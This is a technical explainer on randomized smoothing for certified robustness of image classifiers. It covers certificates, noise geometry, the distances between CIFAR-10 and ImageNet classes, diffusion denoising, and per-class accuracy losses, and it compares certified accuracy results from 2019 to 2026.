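Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a few of the certificates behind a published accuracy may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this, which reduces a certified accuracy of 49% to about 48% for the 500 ImageNet images they tested.

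### Prediction, abstention and cost

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues compare the two most frequent labels and return the leading one if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise, their method abstains. If 100 copies produce only two labels, the leading one needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, whereas certification with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Prediction abstained on 12% of images, most of which the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

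An attacker may be able to exploit these abstentions to keep the system from answering, even within the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that A stays ahead there, but A's share may fall to just above one half, where 100 copies cannot establish a winner. The system then abstains instead of returning a wrong label.

A somewhat smaller radius avoids this. The second proof limits how far the vote share can fall at any given distance, so we can certify a radius within which A keeps at least 60% of the votes. For a share of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.04. A label with a true share of 60% would almost always pass the test with 1,000 copies.

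The main practical drawback is still the number of noisy copies the network must process. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 per image on ImageNet, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the certification copies with a single run of the network and a threshold calibrated on other images. At a radius of 0.14, their method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

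That saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The method limits the average rate at which it approves an input whose label an attacker has changed, here to 5% over future inputs, but it proves nothing about any particular image. It also requires the unaltered images to come from the same source as the calibration images, an assumption the smoothing theorem does not need.

### Why the guarantee does not depend on the data

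Neither proof uses the true labels, the distribution of pictures or the method that produced the base classifier. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) includes this in its definition of a smoothing guarantee, which must hold for every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input.

The smoothed classifier can be stable even when the base classifier is not. Suppose we divide input space into microscopic cells and give each cell label A with probability 0.9 and label B otherwise. Nearly every point is then a microscopic distance from a point with the other label. Yet about 90% of any noise cloud lies in cells labelled A, so the smoothed classifier returns A with a certified radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that stability comes mainly from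 how consistent the base function is around the input, and that the function does not have to be continuous.

Smoothing gives valid certificates for meaningless labels too. If a network learned to call every photograph "cat" when its first pixel value is above 0.5 and "dog" otherwise, smoothing would certify the rule exactly because it is linear. A photograph whose first pixel value is 0.9 would have a certified radius of 0.4, whatever it showed. Swapping the names of two classes throughout the training data would leave every radius unchanged.

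A wrong answer can have a larger radius than a correct one. On the interleaved line, with class A at 0, 10 and 20 and class B at 4, 14 and 24, suppose the base classifier returns the label of the nearest stored point. At σ = 10, the smoothed classifier correctly returns A at 10, with a vote share of 54% and a radius of 0.9. At 4 it incorrectly returns A, with a share of 65% and a radius of 3.9. Both certificates are true because A wins the vote throughout both intervals.

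The same reasoning applies to a picture that an attacker has already altered. If the altered picture has a certified radius of R and the attacker moved it by less than R, the smoothed classifier gives the original picture the same label. So if the certified label is wrong, either the attacker moved the picture by at least R or the smoothed classifier also mislabels the original.

The theorem thus does not assume that nearby inputs tend to share a true class. It does, however, imply a kind of locality in the smoothed classifier's own answers. If two inputs get different answers with certified radii R₁ and R₂, they must be at least R₁ + R₂ apart, since otherwise some point between them would lie within both radii and need both answers.

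The true classes matter only when the answer has to be correct. Suppose images were labelled by whether the first pixel's grey level is odd or even. A base classifier could label clean images perfectly, but noise with σ = 0.25 changes the pixel by about 64 levels, so odd and even would each win about half the votes. The theorem would still hold, but the radius would be practically zero. No other base classifier could do better, because the noise destroys the information about whether the original level was odd or even.

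The correct label's vote share, averaged over all inputs, is the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies. This accuracy cannot exceed that of the best possible guess from a noisy copy, which label stability under noise measures. On the interleaved line at σ = 10, that limit is 56%. For photographs, the limit depends on how much evidence of the class remains after the noise is added.

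## Why classes remain distinguishable under heavy noise

The separation between classes gives no reason to expect a noisy copy of an image to keep its label, because randomized smoothing moves the copy much farther than the smallest gaps between classes. At σ = 0.5, noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about σ√d, or 27.7, and nearly every copy lands between 27 and 28.4 away. The closest test and training images with different labels are only 2.836 apart, about a tenth of that distance. Most pairs of classes are farther apart, but in the measurements of Park and colleagues, the smallest gap between two classes averages 5.475 over all pairs and never exceeds 7.742.

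The mismatch looks even larger on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0, noise moves a photograph by about 388, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Yet Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier for this noise level labels 44% of photographs correctly across 1,000 classes.

### Two images and the line between them

Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog are a distance D apart. Someone adds noise to one of them and shows the result to an observer who knows both originals. If both originals were equally likely to be chosen, the observer's best guess is the one closer to the noisy image.

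To find out how often this guess is wrong, split the noise into the part along the line joining the two images and the part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part takes the noisy image away from both originals equally, so it has no effect on which is closer. The observer errs only if the part along the line carries the image more than halfway to the other original. Along any one direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the probability of an error is

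Φ(−D/(2σ)).

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, because only one of the noise's 3,072 perpendicular components can confuse the observer.

At σ = 0.5 and D = 2.836, a typical noisy copy is 27.71 from its original and 27.86 from the other image. The original is still the closer of the two for 99.8% of copies. The distance to the original varies by about 0.35 from copy to copy, which is more than the difference of about 0.15 between the two distances, but this variation affects both distances almost equally, so it rarely changes which image is closer.

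| Noise level σ | Typical distance the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image | Ideal observer's error for D = 2.836 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 7 in a billion | 1.418 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.23% | 1.418 |
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 7.8% | 1.418 |
| 2.0 | 110.9 | 24% | 1.418 |

The same reasoning explains why people can often recognise a very noisy picture. Differences between classes usually extend over many pixels, and averaging over those pixels cancels most of the noise. Suppose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, perhaps an animal's head, is brighter by 0.5 in every colour in one picture than in another. At σ = 0.5, the noise in each value is as large as the difference. But the average of the patch's 300 values varies by only about 0.03, so the difference is easy to detect.

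### The largest possible radius

The certified radius in the last column is D/2 at every noise level. The correct image receives a share Φ(D/(2σ)) of the votes, and the certificate multiplies σ by Φ⁻¹ of that share, which gives D/2. Heavier noise makes the vote closer but also increases the certified radius for a given vote share. The two effects cancel exactly because the observer's decision boundary is flat, which is the case where the certificate gives the true distance.

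Even if the radius does not depend on σ, heavy noise is useful, partly because of sampling. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, so even an ideal observer needs a σ of at least 0.37 to certify a radius of 1.418. Heavy noise also helps because networks are not ideal observers. As σ approaches zero, the smoothed classifier becomes the same as the base classifier and has the same adversarial examples.

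If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly with a certified radius above D/2 at each, because the two radii cannot add up to more than D. For the two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels, a radius of 2.0 at one would limit the other to 0.836.

This limit is looser for most images, because the nearest image with a different label is farther away. In an average pair of classes, the closest images are 5.475 apart, so both radii could reach 2.74, although photographs outside the dataset could lower this limit.

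### Images with many neighbours

Real images have many neighbours with other labels, and each one gives the noise another direction in which to cause an error. Suppose a cat image has 100 dog images around it, each 2.836 away, in mutually perpendicular directions. An observer who picks the closest original mistakes a noisy copy of the cat for a dog if any of 100 independent noise components exceeds 1.418, half that distance. At σ = 0.5, the observer mislabels 20% of the noisy copies, compared with 0.23% for a single neighbour. With 1,000 such neighbours, the error rate rises to 90%, and a 3,072-dimensional space has room for that many perpendicular directions.

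With 100 neighbours, the certified radius at the cat image is only 0.41, although the nearest point that the observer labels differently is still 1.418 away. With lighter noise, at σ = 0.25, even 1,000 neighbours at this distance would cause errors in only about 7 copies per million.

Confusing an image with a neighbour that has the same label doesn't change the answer. Under heavy noise, an observer may be unable to tell which photograph was the original and still be sure that it showed a cat. Randomized smoothing only requires the class to remain identifiable, which is much easier than recovering the image.

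### Why larger images tolerate more noise

Larger images are easier to tell apart at the same noise level. Replacing each pixel in two images with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles the distance between them, but the noise along the line between them still has a standard deviation of σ. For the two images 2.836 apart, this would reduce the ideal observer's error at σ = 0.5 from 0.23% to 7 in a billion.

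Cohen and colleagues show how to turn any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images of twice the width and height, with twice the certified radius. The new classifier adds twice as much noise to the larger image, averages each 2 × 2 block, which halves the noise level, and then applies the original base classifier. It therefore gives the same answers as the original smoothed classifier gives on the reduced images. They also show a photograph of a hummingbird with noise at σ = 0.5, which is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

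Image size also makes the ImageNet figures less surprising. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels reduces an ImageNet photograph to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and lowers a noise level of 1.0 to 0.14. The full noisy photograph contains at least as much evidence about its class as this smaller version. STL-10 photographs are between the two in size, at 96 × 96 pixels. The closest STL-10 test and training images with different labels are 12.93 apart, so an ideal observer would confuse them only 0.06% of the time at σ = 2.0, which is less often than for the closest CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5.

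When an image's width and height double, it has four times as many coordinates, so an l2 radius of 1.0 allows the same typical change per coordinate as a radius of 0.5 at the original resolution. The larger radius therefore does not mean that the classifier withstands a larger change to each pixel, and certified radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not directly comparable.

### Known images and new photographs

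The two-image calculation shows that every base classifier must mislabel at least 0.23% of the noisy copies of the two closest CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, if the two images are equally likely. But the calculation does not predict how well a network will do, because it assumes an ideal observer who knows both originals in advance.

An observer who had stored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could also recognise most of them under heavy noise. If a training image is at least 5.475 away from every image with a different label, then at σ = 0.5 the chance that a noisy copy is closer to any of the 45,000 images from other classes than to the original is at most 0.1%. This method would work just as well with random labels, since the observer only has to recognise a stored image and look up its label.

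A network has no stored original to match a new photograph against, and the closest training image has the right label only about 35% of the time, even without noise. The network instead has to learn what pictures of cats, for example, have in common and detect it through the noise. The best possible accuracy on noisy images depends on the complete distribution of each class, which nobody knows. A network's accuracy on noisy copies of new photographs gives only a lower bound on it.

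### Training on noisy images

An ordinary network, trained only on clean images, makes poor use of the evidence that remains after noise. In many dimensions, almost no noisy copies land near the original image, so noisy copies and clean images occupy practically separate parts of input space. The training data therefore contains nothing like a noisy copy, and training does not determine the network's output on one.

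*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was much lower for networks trained only on clean images than for networks trained with noise. The theorem still held for the networks trained on clean images, but their votes were too divided to produce useful radii.

The standard remedy is to train on noisy pictures, adding fresh Gaussian noise of level σ each time a picture is used and keeping its original label. Cohen and colleagues justify this by relating the vote to the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The average loss over noisy copies is at least minus the logarithm of the average probability. A low average loss therefore guarantees a high average probability, which is a smooth approximation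 to the correct label's share of the vote.

Later methods train more directly for a large certified radius. Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. MACER maximises the certified radius during training, and Consistency penalises a network for classifying noisy copies of the same picture differently. All of these methods still require training a network specially for smoothing, which takes more computation and can lower accuracy on clean pictures.

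Lin and colleagues try to avoid both this training and the repeated runs of the network. They approximate the network by a linear function around each picture, calculate how noise would spread its class scores, and draw votes from the resulting distribution. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing with much less computation. However, the linear approximation is justified for small changes, and noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 27.7. The statistical bound applies to votes drawn from the approximation, so the radii are only as reliable as the approximation and are not comparable with radii calculated from the network's own votes.

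### Removing the noise before classification

Another approach is to remove the noise and then use an ordinary classifier. Salman et al. (2020) proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, and trained denoisers for it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr et al. (2022) replaced these denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. They used existing diffusion models and classifiers without further training.

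During training, a diffusion model receives mixtures of the form √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise, where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise gets stronger. To classify a picture, Carlini and colleagues repeat the following steps for each noisy copy and count the votes:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the picture.
2. Find the value of α for which (1 − α)/α equals σ², and multiply the noisy picture by √α. It then has the form on which the diffusion model was trained.
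3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.

The diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes 1, and α is 0.5. The smoothing theorem applies unchanged because it allows any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together form one.

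The diffusion model contributes general knowledge of what pictures look like, learned from its training images, but denoising cannot add evidence about what a particular picture showed. Nearly all of input space looks like static, so the model's knowledge rules out almost every point that a noisy copy could have come from. In the example with two images, the best estimate is an average of the two originals, weighted by their probabilities. If the noise has no component along the line between them, then at σ = 0.5 and D = 2.836 the correct original is about ten million times as probable as the other, so the estimate is practically identical to the correct original. At σ = 1.0, the correct original is only 56 times as probable, and the estimate contains a faint trace of the other image.

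A diffusion model normally generates a picture over hundreds of steps, removing a little noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the model estimated the clean picture in one step. They suggest the model has all the available information about the picture at the first step, and later steps lose some of it by adding fresh noise. A single step also makes it practical to denoise the thousands of copies that a certificate requires.

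The denoised image gets less accurate as the noise gets heavier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that its error is σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, with the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the model misjudges the noise in a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of its length, the denoised image is about 2.8 from the original at σ = 0.5 and 5.5 at σ = 1.0. These distances are similar to the gaps between classes, although errors in most directions do not bring an image closer to another class. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

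Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. They adjust random noise step by step to find a denoised picture that the classifier gets wrong, then train the classifier on that picture. They report new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is less convenient than using an existing classifier unchanged, but retraining the classifier takes much less computation than retraining the diffusion model.

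### Choosing the noise level for each image

The best noise level differs from image to image. An image with many close neighbours from other classes needs light noise, while one that is easy to recognise can have a larger radius under heavy noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured the radius of each CIFAR-10 test image at several noise levels and found that the level giving the largest radius varied widely.

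If the noise level depends on the image, an attacker could exploit it, because a small change to the image might switch the level and change the predicted label. Sun and colleagues proved that the usual certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee this, they also smooth the choice of noise level. One smoothed classifier picks a level from a short list and certifies that choice within some radius. A second classifies the image with noise of that level and certifies the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two steps' chances of a false certificate add up. Certifying an image took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

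### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first column of results comes from Cohen and colleagues. The second shows the best earlier method at each radius in a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, and the third shows Carlini and colleagues' own results. The last column comes from Sun and colleagues, after they adapted the classifier to the noise levels chosen for each image. The noise levels listed apply to the 2019 and 2022 results.

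| l2 radius | σ | Noise training, 2019 | Best other method up to 2022 | Diffusion denoising, 2022 | Noise level chosen per image, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 17.0% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | – |

Diffusion denoising brought the largest improvement at small radii. Carlini and colleagues write that it beats earlier methods up to a radius of 2 on ImageNet, but in their table an earlier method is slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten percentage points better at 3.0.

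Denoising accounts for only part of the improvement. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 305 million parameters, labels 88.6% of clean photographs correctly and was trained on extra data that the earlier methods did not use. The original denoised smoothing, which used weaker denoisers and classifiers, reached only 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

Between 2019 and 2022, the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier rose from 67% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, from 57% to 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and from 44% to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The noise was the same in both years, so whatever caused the improvement, the noisy photographs must already have contained much evidence that the 2019 networks did not use.

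More recent figures are not always higher. Sun and colleagues improve on the previous best method for choosing a noise level per image by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These gains are relative, so the first is an increase from 55.8% to 60.6%. In their tests, diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than their method at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The advantage of their method is that the same system also certifies 17.0% of photographs at a radius of 2.0, which is out of reach at σ = 0.5 with the 10,000 copies they used.

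Ordinary smoothing with a mid-sized network has changed little. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a ResNet, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019, and measured a certified accuracy of 56.08% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5. They cite 35.0% at the same radius for a method that analyses the network directly and needs only one run per image.

On CIFAR-10, the improvement from diffusion denoising is smaller. In the next table, the second column compares each radius with 1.418, half the smallest distance between test and training images with different labels. The last column gives the results after Carlini and colleagues trained the classifier further on denoised images.

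| l2 radius | Radius as a share of 1.418 | Noise training, 2019 | Best other method up to 2022 | Diffusion denoising with further training, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 61% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 43% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 32% | 52.4% | 48.7% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 22% | 39.8% | 35.5% |

The 2019 results use σ = 0.25 at the smallest radius and σ = 0.5 at the others. Without further training, diffusion denoising reached 63.0% at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25. Sun and colleagues got 57.0% when they ran the same method at the same noise level. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. At this radius, using fewer copies raises the share of correct votes that an image typically needs from about 97.9% to 98.2%. Differences of a few percentage points between publications may therefore reflect how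 each group ran the method.

### Certified radii and the distances between classes

The distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow a radius of 1.418 at every test image. But diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 certified only 19.5% of test images at a radius of 1.25 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. The distances between images don't explain why the other 80% fell short. The network may recognise the class poorly under noise, the noise may reach too many neighbours, or the certificate may underestimate the true radius because the boundary is curved. Certified accuracy alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

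The method that chooses a noise level for each image certifies 3.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2.5, well above 1.418. This is consistent with the limit on the sum of two radii, because those images can be much farther than 2.836 from any image with another label.

For ImageNet, only a rough comparison is possible. Enlarging STL-10 photographs from 96 × 96 to 224 × 224 pixels would increase their smallest gap from 12.93 to about 30. Half of that is 15, well above the largest radius in the ImageNet table, 3.0. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many very similar, so its closest images with different labels are probably much less than 30 apart.

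Certified accuracy also measures how stable labels are under noise. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0, a classifier must give the same label to at least 99.87% of a photograph's noisy copies. The best method in the table does this with the correct label for 23.4% of ImageNet photographs. It mislabels at most about one in 740 noisy copies of each of these photographs, even though the noise moves them as far as black is from white.

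## What smoothing loses when classes are thin or interleaved

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, tested smoothing on data where nearby inputs usually have different labels. They gave every MNIST digit a label drawn at random from 0 to 9, so an image shares its label with its nearest neighbour about 10% of the time instead of about 97%. They trained a small network on noisy copies, measured its accuracy with and without smoothing, and repeated the procedure 30 times with new random labels.

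The network trained without noise reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every trial by memorising their labels. This accuracy fell steadily as the training noise increased, and smoothing always lowered it further. Accuracy on test images stayed near 10%, because random labels can't be predicted.

Smoothing does extra damage when the labels are random because it classifies an image by a vote over the answers around it. The vote does little harm with the real labels, since most of those answers agree, but with random labels nine in ten neighbours count towards some other digit.

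The networks' failure in this experiment doesn't show that noise makes the labels impossible to recover, since an observer who had stored the training images could still recognise many of them and look up their labels. Gao and colleagues also report that the training loss stayed higher with noise, so part of the fall may have occurred because memorising 60,000 arbitrary labels is hard when the copies change every time.

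With the real labels, accuracy on clean images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs also fell as the noise increased, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Accuracy under attack first rose with the noise level and then declined.

### A noise threshold for arbitrary labels

Gao and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem about a simple voting rule. At any location, each training input counts as a vote for its own label, weighted in proportion to the chance that noise would move the input there. With Gaussian noise, an input at distance r has weight exp(−r²/(2σ²)), compared with 1 for an input at the location itself.

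An input is sure to keep its label, whatever labels the others have, only if its own weight exceeds the total weight of all the others. The theorem (Theorem 6) states that there is a threshold noise level with two properties:

- Below the threshold, every training input outweighs all the others combined, so the rule can reproduce any labelling of the training data.
- Above it, at least one input no longer does. If that input has one label and all the others have another, the rule gets it wrong.

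The threshold depends on the most crowded input, much as separation depends on the closest pair. If m other inputs all lie at distance r from some input, the noise level must stay below r/√(2 ln m). This limit is 0.33r for m = 100 and 0.21r for m = 50,000.

Exceeding the threshold rules out at least one labelling, but not necessarily the real one. The two arrangements of points on a line defined earlier show the difference.

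| Arrangement | Threshold for arbitrary labels | Noise level at which the rule first gets an actual label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved (A at 0, 10, 20; B at 4, 14, 24) | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Adjacent blocks of 100 points | 0.37 | never |

The blocks have a much lower threshold because the points at 100 and 100.1 nearly coincide. Yet the rule labels all 200 points correctly at any noise level, since every point has more weight on its own side than on the other. With the interleaved labels, the rule fails soon after the noise passes the threshold. The accuracy lost on a real task therefore depends on whether the rule can still reproduce the real labelling, not on the threshold alone. Heavy noise favours labellings in which neighbours agree.

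### A class between two regions of another

Suppose class A fills a slab of width w, a layer between two parallel flat boundaries, and class B fills everything on both sides. The base classifier is perfect. A point in the middle of the slab keeps its label as long as at least half of its noisy copies stay inside, which requires

2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1 > ½, or σ < 0.74w.

The table shows results for w = 2, where the centre is a distance of 1 from the nearest point with another label. The last column gives the distance from the centre at which the smoothed classifier's answer changes.

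| Noise level σ | Votes for A at the centre | Certified radius | Actual distance to a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

If B were on only one side, the certified radius would be 1 at every noise level. The second boundary reduces A's share of the votes, even though it is no closer than the first. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier is still almost as robust as the base classifier's boundaries allow, but the certificate proves only about half of that robustness. By σ = 1.5, the smoothed classifier no longer predicts A anywhere, so it mislabels every point in the slab.

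Whether a real class is thin in this sense depends on how many pixels its defining feature covers. Suppose class A contains the CIFAR-10 photographs with average brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortest path from one limit to the other changes all 3,072 coordinates by 0.2, so the slab is 11.1 wide in l2 distance and survives noise up to σ = 8.2. If the same limits applied to the first coordinate alone, the slab would be 0.2 wide and would vanish at σ = 0.15.

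Smoothing also cuts off a region's corners, even when the region extends without limit. Let A be a quarter of the plane, bounded by two perpendicular lines. At the corner, A gets only a quarter of the votes. Along the diagonal, A wins a majority only at distances of more than 0.77σ from the corner, so the depth of the cut is proportional to σ. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved a similar result for cones in any number of dimensions. With two classes, if a region fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space, smoothing with heavy enough noise pulls the region back from the cone's tip.

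### Regions bounded in every direction

Compact regions disappear much sooner in high dimensions. Noise moves an input by about σ√d, so a ball centred on the input needs about that radius to contain half of the noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the radius is 27.7. Nearly all the copies land at almost the same distance from the input, so the share inside the ball rises sharply with its radius. A ball of radius 26 contains fewer than one copy in a million, one of radius 27 about 2%, and one of radius 28.4 about 97%.

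A ball of radius 27.7 around a uniformly grey picture contains the whole cube of possible CIFAR-10 images. Yet if the base classifier assigned a label only inside this ball, that label could not win a majority anywhere once σ exceeded about 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues give a limit of 0.707 for such a region, whatever the dimension. This limit is slightly too high, and their numerical results for balls in up to 50 dimensions agree with the calculation that gives 0.5.

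Cohen and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers at σ = 1.0. At that noise level, nearly all the votes come from noisy copies far outside the cube of valid pixel values, with some pixels darker than black or brighter than white. Their networks must therefore give the same label to points far outside the cube. A single value out of range puts a copy outside the cube, so even for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, more than half of the copies fall outside once σ exceeds 0.14.

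Networks can extend labels this far because they respond to coarse patterns. If a network averages blocks of pixels before classifying the image, it gives the same label to every point with the same averages, however much the individual pixels vary. Its "cat" region is then narrow in some directions and unlimited in many others. A base classifier may also clip its input, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1, which gives every point outside the cube the label of a point on its surface.

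Smoothing therefore depends partly on how the classifier labels points that can't be photographs. No fact about photographs determines whether a point with a pixel value of −0.7 shows a cat. The training method decides how the classes divide the space these points occupy, and a poor division can make the vote unreliable even if photographs of different classes are far apart.

### Unequal losses between classes

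If smoothing shrinks some classes and expands others, average accuracy will hide the loss of accuracy in the classes that shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for each CIFAR-10 class. They trained the networks with the same noise level as they used for smoothing. The average radius in the table covers all images and counts misclassified ones as zero.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy of the worst class | Accuracy of the best class | Average certified radius, all images | Average certified radius, correct images only |
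|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As σ increases, the average radius of correctly classified images keeps growing, but fewer images are classified correctly, so the average radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Accuracy drops most for cats. In one comparison, it fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, where accuracy for ships was still 68%.

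The gap between classes is far wider for networks trained only on clean images. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy, while one class had 98%. These networks evidently gave almost every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median class accuracy fell from 78% to 10%, but the best class still reached 82%.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance to shrinking regions. They proved that regions of certain shapes shrink, but they did not measure the shapes of real networks' regions. The imbalance could also have a simpler cause. Cats and dogs look alike, and when noise hides the difference between two classes, a classifier is most accurate if it assigns all the doubtful cases to one of them.

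*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* constructs a case where training on noisy inputs makes a classifier mislabel most of one class. Suppose half of all inputs lie at 0 and belong to class 1. The rest belong to class 2, with 40% of all inputs at −0.01 and 10% at 0.99. Without noise, the classes are perfectly separable. With noise at σ = 0.7, the groups at −0.01 and 0 are almost indistinguishable, and since the group at 0 is larger, a classifier trained on noisy inputs labels both as class 1. Its accuracy is then 100% on class 1 but only 20% on class 2.

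Training on more noisy copies of each image did not solve the problem. With 10 copies instead of one, the worst class at σ = 0.5 improved from 46% to 51%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero. An exact training method should not get worse with more copies, so the collapse is probably an optimisation failure. Even in the better results, the best class is about 30 percentage points ahead of the worst.

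### How the labels of empty space can ruin the vote

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example in which smoothing fails even though the classes are well separated. The inputs fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, with a gap of 2 between them. The base classifier returns "minus" inside the left disc and "plus" everywhere else, and it makes no errors.

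Głuch and Urbanke show that if σ is at least 1.4826, the smoothed classifier returns "plus" everywhere and gets half of all inputs wrong. That threshold is for a slab of width 2, which contains the disc. The disc itself loses its majority even at its centre once σ exceeds 0.85.

The problem is how the base classifier labels the space around the left disc. If it returned "minus" to the left of the vertical line halfway between the discs and "plus" to the right, it would be just as accurate on the data, and smoothing would never change its predictions. Training on noisy copies of the data tends to produce this boundary, because noisy points to the left of the line are more likely to have come from the left disc.

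Głuch and Urbanke consider instead weighting each vote by how common inputs are at that location, so that points in empty space don't count. In the two-disc example this works at every noise level, since the points of a disc are always closer on average to one another than to the other disc. But the standard certificate does not cover such a vote, because its proof requires the voting points to be distributed the same way around every input.

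Restricting the vote to data can also spread errors. Głuch and Urbanke construct a class with a dense central cluster and a vast number of sparse clusters around it, and a base classifier that errs only in the centre. The central cluster is so dense that its points outvote each sparse cluster's own points, even for inputs in that sparse cluster. In 3,072 dimensions, the base classifier would be wrong on fewer than one input in 20 trillion, but the smoothed classifier would be wrong on at least 25% of inputs. All of these clusters have the same true label, so the added errors come from the base classifier's mistakes in the centre, not from neighbours with different labels.

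Głuch and Urbanke limit this by dividing input space at random into small cells and taking a separate vote among the data in each cell. If every cell is smaller than the gap between the classes, the data in each cell share one true label, and errors cannot spread beyond the cell. The new classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is then at most twice the base classifier's. An attacker gains nothing by moving an input within its cell, so only inputs near a cell boundary are vulnerable.

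However, in high dimensions, almost every point in a cell is close to a wall. To keep the share of vulnerable inputs below about α in d dimensions, the guarantee requires classes to be separated by roughly d/α times the size of the attack. With d = 3,072, α = 0.1 and the smallest l2 gap between CIFAR-10 classes, it covers attacks of only about 0.0001, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. If the photographs lay on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, the figure would be about 0.03. The method also needs enough unlabelled examples to take a vote in each cell. For now, it is only a theoretical alternative to smoothing.

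### When training with noise helps

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that training on noisy inputs is not always worthwhile, even though the division of empty space matters so much. They assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the noisy inputs, and ask how often the smoothed version of that classifier is wrong on clean inputs.

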